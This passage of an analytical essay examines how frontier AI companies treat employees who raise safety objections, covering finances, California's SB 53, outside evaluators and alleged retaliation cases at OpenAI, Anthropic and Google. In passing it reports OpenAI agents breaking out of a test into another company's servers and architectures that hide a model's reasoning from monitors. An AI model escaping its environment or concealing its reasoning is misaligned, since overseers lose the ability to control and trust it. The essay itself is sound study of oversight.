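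Even where the reply succeeds, the explanations suggest different remedies. If retaliation depends on the accused manager's rank, a company could reduce it by sending complaints to someone who does not report to that manager. If it depends on how much the whole company relies on what the employee challenged, that person may be under the same pressure.

| Explanation | What it predicts for core and peripheral objections | What would count against it |
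|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the practice | More punishment for core objections, even when they are otherwise alike | Equal treatment of core and peripheral objectors with the same standing, conduct and audience |
| Challenge to authority | Equal risk for equal defiance | More punishment for quiet core objections than for open defiance over a side product |
| Going public | Equal risk when the audience is the same | More punishment for core objections among employees who all stayed internal |
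| Rank of the accused | Equal risk when the accused have the same rank | High risk for core objections that implicate only junior staff |
| Weak position of the employee | Equal risk for equally replaceable staff, and less for core objectors if they are more valued | Punishment of scarce experts who object to the main product, while easily replaced peripheral objectors keep their jobs |
| Managers' motives and emotions | Highest risk where managers feel personally threatened, whatever the practice earns | Equally harsh treatment by managers with no personal attachment to the practice |
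| Norms and attachment | Highest risk where the objection offends the organization's self-image | Hostility that follows revenue even where staff care little about the product |
| Employer's stated reason | Equal treatment of objectors and other staff with the same conduct and work | Dismissal of objectors for breaches that other staff survive |

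## What does the argument predict at a frontier AI developer?

We need to estimate what frontier AI developers depend on before we can use Near and Miceli's argument to make predictions about them. This became easier in 2026, when several of the companies prepared to sell shares to the public and details of their finances came out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI depend on

Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells access to them. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, which US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic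 has to keep releasing models they prefer to a rival's.

Anthropic's own bills are far less flexible. It has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, and it must pay much of this even if its customers use little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so $475 billion is about seven years of revenue at that rate.

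A bad month would still not ruin the company. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has $131 billion left of the $141 billion it has raised. It spent about $12 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the cash would last more than five years. The bills will grow, though, as the commitments fall due. In the short run, falling behind its rivals is a bigger risk to Anthropic than running out of money.

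Anthropic could fall behind quickly. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", which means using its models to build better ones. An employee who objects to that use of Claude is therefore making a core objection, even though no customer pays for that use.

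OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has depended more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), so about three of every five dollars it spent had to come from sources other than customers. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic filed at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). By October, observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

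A planned stock market listing makes bad publicity more expensive. If an employee's public objection cut a $1 trillion valuation by 1%, the owners, including colleagues who hold shares, would lose $10 billion.

Investors may still have little direct say over how managers respond. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the co-founders own, so investors will not be able to outvote the founders on those matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will elect most of the board. Investors can still refuse to buy more shares.

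Some frontier developers are less exposed. Google still earns most of its money from advertising, so a delay to its Gemini models threatens a smaller share of its revenue. The delay may threaten Google's strategy just as much, though, if managers believe AI will replace search.

### Which objections would cost the company most?

No company publishes what it would lose by agreeing to each kind of objection, so the order below is a rough estimate based on the figures above.

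| What the employee asks for | What the company would lose | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a flagship model | Much of its future revenue and its place near the frontier | Very high |
| Move a large share of computing to safety research | Speed in building the next model | High, rising with the share |
| Keep a safety technique that slows capability | Some performance, and customers who dislike the restrictions | Medium to high |
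| Delay a flagship model by a few weeks for testing | Anything from a few weeks' extra revenue to a lasting loss of customers | Low to high |
| End one contract | The contract's value, and sometimes the goodwill of other customers | Usually low to medium |
| Drop a secondary feature | The revenue from that feature | Low |
| Change office conduct | Almost no revenue, though a manager may lose standing | Very low |

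Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. Moving a tenth of that to safety research would have taken about $970 million of computing away from other work. The company's loss would probably be smaller than that, because it would still own the results and some safety research also improves products.

Safety techniques can reduce revenue as well as speed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers complained that the models refused too many requests. An employee who wanted to keep those safeguards would be asking the company to keep frustrating its paying customers.

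Ending a contract can cost a company more than the contract is worth. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

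The dependence argument predicts little retaliation against employees who complain about office conduct, because a company loses almost nothing by telling a manager to stop shouting at people. If these employees fare as badly as those who object to the flagship model, managers are probably defending their authority.

### Why the cost of a short delay depends on rivals

Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month and expects a new model to add $400 million a month. If no rival releases anything important, a one-month delay costs at most $400 million, and less if customers buy later. But if a rival releases a better model during that month, and customers who account for 5% of revenue switch to it for a year, the company loses another $3 billion (0.05 × $5 billion × 12), so the delay costs more than eight times as much.

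Customers with long contracts cannot switch as easily. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year deals with a minimum spend, and Kahn reports that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. The more customers sign such deals, the less money Anthropic loses from a delay.

If every company waits, none gains customers from the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. An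 employee who says the whole industry should slow down is therefore close to agreeing with the chief executive, while one who says Anthropic should delay its next model alone is making a core objection.

A delay can also save money if the alternative is a government order, so a month of extra testing may be the cheaper option if managers think an order is likely. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

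### Five predictions

Combined with the cost model, these estimates lead to five predictions.

1. **Companies refuse more often when the challenged practice is more central.** Managers should be much readier to change office conduct or drop a minor feature than to cancel a flagship model. Their answers to requests for a short delay should vary with what rivals are doing. The prediction fails if staff win cancellations of flagship models as often as they get minor features dropped.

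2. **Retaliation also increases with centrality, but only when punishing someone makes a forced change less likely.** An employee who says that advanced AI could be catastrophic reveals nothing new, because Anthropic warns investors of the same thing and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Punishing that employee would protect very little. Someone with an unpublished test result about a model due out next week could do the company much more damage, and should be in more danger.

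3. **Companies punish scarce researchers less than staff they can easily replace.** A researcher whom rivals want to hire can leave within weeks, and colleagues may follow. The surveys of other workplaces gave this idea mixed support. It may also become less true over time, because Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The more of a researcher's work the models can do, the less the company loses by dismissing that person.

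4. **Objections that help to ship a safer product meet less hostility than objections to shipping it.** Suppose a tester finds that a model reveals customers' data and proposes a two-day fix. This saves the company from a scandal at little cost. Another tester finds the same flaw and argues that the company should abandon the model, which asks for far more. If managers are defending their authority, the two should fare alike as long as they are equally insistent.

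5. **A reputation for safety is itself something a company depends on, and this protects quiet objectors but endangers public ones.** The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors, and reports that its safety reputation attracted a researcher who joined in 2026. Punishing someone for a safety concern could cost such a company recruits and customers, so staff who object quietly should be safer there than at a company with no such reputation. But an employee who publicly accuses it of breaking its safety promises is attacking part of what it sells. That employee should meet a harsher response than someone who makes the same accusation at another company.

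When an employee disclosed secrets, such as unpublished test results, the second prediction is hard to separate from the employer's explanation. It is useful to compare these cases with those of employees who leaked equally sensitive material for other reasons, such as to impress a friend or help a start-up.

To test the fifth prediction, researchers have to classify each objection as quiet or public before they learn how the company responded, and use the same rule for every company.

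### What punishing an objector now costs

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes it legally riskier for companies to punish some employees. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as such companies from public information. Developers seldom publish their training figures, so outsiders may not know whether the law applies to a particular company.

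The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. In court, the burden of proof falls mostly on the company, as it does under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

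A court can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue one, the court must consider whether the punishment will frighten other covered employees out of using their rights. An order within weeks could undo some of that fear, but damages paid years later could not.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee each month what they have done about the report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

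LawAI finds several gaps in SB 53. The law does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them for safety testing, and it does not forbid companies from identifying the author of an anonymous report. San Francisco Public Press reports that the legislature weakened several provisions before passing the law, including the whistleblower protection.

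The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. Anthropic earned that much in less than five seconds at its third-quarter rate. Damages, legal fees and publicity from an employee's lawsuit would cost far more, but even these are small compared with the $3.4 billion delay in the example above.

### Does the law protect an objection to a release date?

Suppose an engineer in California tells a manager that a new model needs four more weeks of testing, and that releasing it on the planned date would be legal. California's general whistleblower law would not protect the engineer, because it covers only suspected violations of the law. SB 53 would do so only if the engineer is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a catastrophic risk.

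The legal definition of that risk, also on FindLaw, is narrow. The model must be likely enough to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

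An engineer who fears that the model will help someone make a nerve agent therefore has a good claim to protection. An engineer who fears that it will encourage vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves probably has no protection under this part of the law, however many teenagers use it, because that harm does not fit any of the listed routes. An engineer who only thinks the testing was sloppy has no protection either.

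SB 53 can also make an early release illegal. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, and they must publish a report on a new model before releasing it. If a company promises a particular test in its framework and skips it to meet a release date, the engineer can report a violation of the law. LawAI notes that California's general law then protects any employee, including those who are not "covered employees" under SB 53. A company that wants freedom over its schedule therefore has a reason to promise little in its framework.

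So California law gives the weakest protection to the most ordinary objection to a flagship model, that the company should wait until it knows more. Managers have a lot to lose by agreeing to a delay when rivals are close, and the law does little to deter them from punishing the person who asks for one.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. An engineer employed in New York who objected to a lawful release would be more likely to be protected, but would still need to describe a danger to the public.

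No general federal law protects private employees who warn of conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen them. Their paper also identifies whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft.

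Congress could also weaken state protections. A House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also have overridden them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, and none of the three would override stronger state laws.

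### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

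These evaluators could reduce what a company gains by silencing an employee. Suppose an employee has found a flaw in a model that would cost $1 billion to withdraw. Without evaluators, dismissing the employee cuts the chance of a forced withdrawal from 10% to 4%, which saves an expected $60 million. If evaluators would probably find the flaw anyway, the dismissal cuts the chance only from 10% to 9%, which saves an expected $10 million. If retaliation costs $30 million, it is worthwhile only without evaluators.

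This works only if the evaluators can see the same evidence as the employee and publish what they find. An evaluator whose agreement covers cyberattacks may never look at how a model responds to teenagers. Evaluators also cannot reinstate a dismissed employee.

Employees may not be safe talking to outside evaluators either. SB 53's list of people who can receive a protected report does not mention them, and LawAI notes that the law does not protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation. Whether an engineer may show METR an unpublished test result therefore depends largely on the company's confidentiality rules, which managers write and interpret.

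## What happened when AI staff objected to the main models or the pace of building them?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluator METR. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The company says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

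### OpenAI and the monitoring of Astra, 2026

Models work through hard problems by writing intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to a scratchpad. A model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down a partial result and reads it back in the next. Safety researchers can also read the scratchpad, and may notice that a model is planning to cheat.

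On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with an architecture that could make this reasoning harder to monitor. In this technique, called recurrent depth, a model generally runs the same layers several times before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

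OpenAI's leaders shared the worry, at least in public. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, that asked developers to report on this.

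How much Korbak, Wang and Balesni were asking OpenAI to give up depends on which of their requests we count. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they write that companies that rely on monitoring for safety should not pursue developments that make models even harder to monitor. For OpenAI this could mean giving up further gains from a technique used in its flagship models, which makes it a core objection. But they published the letter a week after losing their jobs.

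While they were employees, Korbak had looked for the cause of the drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, and Balesni had worked on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. A joint commitment would harm OpenAI much less than stopping alone, because its rivals would give up the same technique. Balesni also understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this work. Managers may therefore never have seen the two researchers as objectors.

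The three say they used only channels that their jobs gave them. They deny leaking to The Information and say the article undermined their work on limits across companies. Their contact with METR came from an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation.

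OpenAI said on October 1 that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) carried reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. After the letter came out, OpenAI replied on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics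 and did not link the dismissals to METR. Employers often keep such details private, partly to protect the people they dismiss, so OpenAI's silence about them is weak evidence either way.

The three describe different reasons:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI gave its reason verbally and not in writing. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was going on.
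- **Wang** says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

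No court or agency has established why OpenAI dismissed them, so these are cases of alleged retaliation.

The cost model predicts that a company will punish employees when doing so makes a forced change less likely. The dismissals could have done little to hide anything, because METR had published its report in late August and The Information's article was already a month old. They might still make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, as the three say they fear.

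They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. It did not, and in November it announced its agreement with METR, which is more formal than having one employee in close contact with an evaluator. A company might want a formal arrangement to keep embarrassing findings from spreading, or because staff had been careless with secrets.

A company should also be reluctant to lose researchers like Korbak and Balesni. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another evaluator. Rivals would probably hire either of them. Their dismissal counts against the prediction that scarce researchers are safer from retaliation, unless OpenAI thought their conduct was serious or it had a great deal to protect.

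OpenAI's explanation fits the fact that all three worked on safety about as well as the dependence argument does. If 5% of OpenAI's staff work on safety and the company had chosen three people at random, the chance that all three worked on safety would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But people who never talk to outside organizations have few chances to break rules about talking to them. If safety staff made up 80% of those who regularly exchange technical documents with outsiders, the chance that three people chosen at random from that group all worked on safety would be 0.8³, or about one in two.

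Three undisclosed facts would help decide between these explanations. The first is what the three employees shared and which written rule applied that day. The second is how OpenAI treated other staff who made similar mistakes, such as opening an executive's email. The third is when and why the investigation began. If OpenAI was looking for The Information's source, it may have started with people it knew were worried about monitoring, then found breaches it would have overlooked in anyone else.

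Korbak and colleagues mention a larger group that could be studied, the 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They also mention that Wang had coined the term "pacing". The signers publicly put their names to a petition about how fast the company builds its main product. If 2% of all staff would lose their jobs within six months for ordinary reasons, about eight signers would too, so a few dismissals among them would not prove retaliation. Only OpenAI could compare the signers' dismissals, appraisals and transfers with those of similar staff who did not sign.

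### Anthropic after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026

On September 8, 2026, three weeks before the OpenAI dismissals, Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Coxon had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

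Coxon objected to the AI race itself, and few objections could be more central to the business. The objection also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which published its prospectus the following month.

Coxon went straight to the public, and only when he was leaving. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he gave up his equity, but it is unclear whether he had to do this to speak freely or left before the shares were his. If Anthropic had made the shares conditional on silence, that would be a threat against objectors even though nobody dismissed him.

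Employees who agreed with Coxon and stayed are a more useful test. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher and the senior colleague in news reports, called Coxon "correct" and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Three days after Coxon's post, Solender described both as current employees and reported no action against them.

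Anthropic's response was restrained. It sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to a New York City Council hearing on October 5 where Coxon was also due to testify. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Anthropic agreed to appear after the council speaker's office warned it might issue a subpoena, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

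If Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, projects and standing, their case would be a counterexample to a simple version of Near and Miceli's argument, in which a more central objection always brings more punishment. The case would fit the cost model better. Hubinger and Marks had disclosed no test results or secrets, and their chief executive had already warned about the risks. Dismissing them that week could also have made outside intervention more likely, since dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. If a dismissal raised the chance of a costly law by even one percentage point, Anthropic would have been worse off.

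But this explanation could fit either outcome. If Anthropic had dismissed Hubinger, we could have said it was protecting its main business, and since it didn't, we can say it feared a backlash. To test the explanation, we have to say in advance when a backlash would matter less. That should be true once Congress and the press move on, or when the employee is junior and unknown outside the company. If the explanation is right, we would expect Anthropic to treat such an employee worse, or to quietly move Hubinger to less important work a few months later.

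Other explanations fit as well. If companies punish people who offend their norms, Hubinger and Marks were safe because many people at Anthropic already believe what they wrote. If managers mainly punish people who are easy to replace, a senior safety researcher was safe because they would be hard to replace. Neither explanation depends on how much the company would lose by slowing down.

Coxon said that people who build AI think it may kill everyone, and he accused the companies of acting irresponsibly. The words Hubinger posted support the statement about belief. Someone who says only that AI is dangerous has not objected to anything the employer does, and may even be helping it argue for regulation. The prediction that a company with a reputation for safety responds more harshly to public accusations applies to Coxon's accusation, which he made after resigning, when Anthropic could no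 longer demote or dismiss him.

Anthropic could still have tried to discredit Coxon, as Brown & Williamson did with Wigand, but the coverage that week described no such attempt. The company may have had little need to, since a senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of people who make them.

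A better test would be how Anthropic treats a current employee who says publicly that the company should delay its next model and supports this with evidence it has not released. We can infer little about this from Coxon's case.

### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements, 2024

One of OpenAI's disputes with staff in the spring of 2024 closely resembles the later dismissals. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies, especially China's, from stealing its models and algorithms.

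The memo was about OpenAI's models, its most valuable property, but the request in it did not challenge anything the business depended on. Although better security would have cost money and slowed researchers' access, OpenAI could have kept every product, and it would have gained if the memo was right about the spies. Near and Miceli's argument therefore predicts little retaliation for the request.

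Aschenbrenner first raised the problem inside the company, and after a major security incident he gave the memo to the board. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, which draws on a 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner, the human resources department called the concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says investigators had asked about his views on safety and the team's loyalty to the company.

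Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI is another case of alleged retaliation. The company's stated reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner says this refers to a planning document about safety that he checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

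If Aschenbrenner's account is right, it counts against the prediction that companies respond mildly to objections that help them ship a safer product. It fits better with retaliation for challenging authority, because he had bypassed his managers and gone to the board. He may also have embarrassed them, since a memo about weak security is much more damaging to managers once an incident has shown that it was right. The Challenger engineers' warnings similarly became dangerous to their managers after the shuttle was lost.

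The later case gives some support to OpenAI's explanation. In 2024 and again in 2026, the company dismissed someone who had shared documents with outside safety researchers and who says he had removed the sensitive parts. A company that strictly enforces its rules on outside sharing would do this whether or not the person had objected to anything. It would help to know how many staff had sent drafts to outside researchers and kept their jobs, and whether OpenAI was already investigating Aschenbrenner before the memo reached the board.

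Jan Leike's complaint was more central to OpenAI's business. Leike had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. On leaving in May 2024, Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. If the argument is right, a company will resist requests for computing power because it is expensive to give up.

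Leike says he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time before he resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had just dissolved the team, replied in public that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reports that a few weeks later Altman announced a new safety committee, which he would lead.

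OpenAI therefore seems to have resisted a costly request without punishing the person who made it. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, which shows that OpenAI had little power over a researcher whom rivals wanted. OpenAI looked much like Luders's vacillators in those months, since it dismissed one critic in April, lost another in May and then set up a safety committee. The same events would fit a company that had changed its mind about how to organize safety work. OpenAI's records of how much computing power each research team requested and received would show whether it broke its promise to Leike's team and whether other teams did any better.

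The exit agreements are the best documented of these cases. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

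OpenAI's threat works the way threats do in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. The company says it never carried the threat out, so it lost almost nothing by making it, yet former employees could not safely ignore it. The threat may have kept some of them quiet for years. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. They may have had little to report, or the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

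OpenAI used the same terms for people who objected to its main models and for people with unrelated complaints, so the agreements do not show that it was specifically protecting its core practices. The terms would support the argument if OpenAI had tightened them as its revenue from ChatGPT grew, but they would not be evidence either way if its lawyers had copied them from a standard form. The drafts and emails of the people who wrote the terms would settle this.

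Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Kokotajlo is right, some objections to the core business never got far enough for anyone to retaliate.

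### Google and the paper on large language models, 2020 and 2021

At Google, the dispute was about a research paper that two employees wanted to publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a team studying the ethics of AI, wrote it with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues that very large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from text that nobody has properly examined, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. It recommends that researchers consider these problems before building a model, and spend more effort on choosing and documenting its training text.

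In 2020, ChatGPT was two years away and Google sold no chatbot, so language models were less obviously a core practice than they are today. About 80% of Google's parent company's revenue came from advertising. But Google used a language model called BERT to interpret almost every English search, so language models already helped produce the results it sold advertisements beside.

But the paper was mainly about the race to build ever larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, was about 500 times the size of the largest BERT. Google could have accepted every recommendation and kept its search engine running, with more work on documentation, so agreeing would have cost it little revenue. The effect on its strategy was harder to estimate, since Google researchers published a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021 and the company may already have expected to depend on such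 systems. Anyone who classifies the paper as a core objection today is probably influenced by what happened later.

Gebru and her coauthors submitted their paper for internal approval, as Google's researchers ordinarily do. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the team had submitted it a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. He said it ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased, and did not meet Google's standard for publication. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

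Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent a mailing list of colleagues an email that criticized Google's record on diversity and told them to stop writing documents about it, because nothing would change. In early December 2020 a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation, and that her employment would end at once because parts of the email were inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

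Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Members of her team said Google often approved papers at shorter notice, and one former colleague said Google had checked his papers for confidential material but never for how well they covered earlier research.

Mitchell searched her own work account for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked the account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had in effect made a second objection, to Google's treatment of Gebru. Gebru's and Mitchell's departures both count as alleged retaliation.

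Dismissing authors was a poor way to suppress the paper, if that was Google's aim, because Bender and McMillan-Major did not work there and could publish without its permission. The paper came out in March 2021 and received far more attention than most research papers. The cost model therefore predicts little gain from punishing Gebru, unless managers wanted to discourage similar papers. Removing Google employees' names from the paper would have made sense if Google mainly wanted to avoid appearing to endorse the criticism.

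Gebru's challenge to her managers' authority explains her departure at least as well as Google's dependence on what she criticized. She had demanded information from managers, set conditions for staying and told colleagues to stop cooperating with one of the company's programs. Google gave her email to colleagues as its reason for ending her employment immediately. Norms may also have mattered. Gebru is a Black woman who had often criticized how the company treated Black staff and women, and Kenny and Gaffney's view implies that such a person loses credibility more easily. Google says it dismissed Mitchell for breaking a rule. To test that explanation, we need to know whether it dismissed other managers who had copied similar files.

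Google could test the dependence argument with its own records of paper reviews. Suppose it received 200 papers at less than two weeks' notice, of which 10 criticized language models. If it blocked 4 of those 10 and only 1 of the other 190, the rates would be 40% and about 0.5%, and lateness could not explain the difference. If it blocked 1 of the 10 and 19 of the 190, both rates would be 10%, and Dean's account would look right. Google investigated Gebru's departure and in February 2021 announced changes to how it handles research reviews and sensitive departures, but it did not publish the investigation's findings.

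## What happened when AI staff objected to contracts and secondary products?

If Near and Miceli are right, employees who object to a single contract or a minor feature should face milder treatment than those who object to the main models. Google is a good first case because its staff have protested against several government contracts since 2018 and the company has responded differently each time.

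### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, which used AI to label objects in drone footage and help analysts identify targets. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The Washington Times (2018) cites a report that Greene admitted that the backlash had led to the decision.

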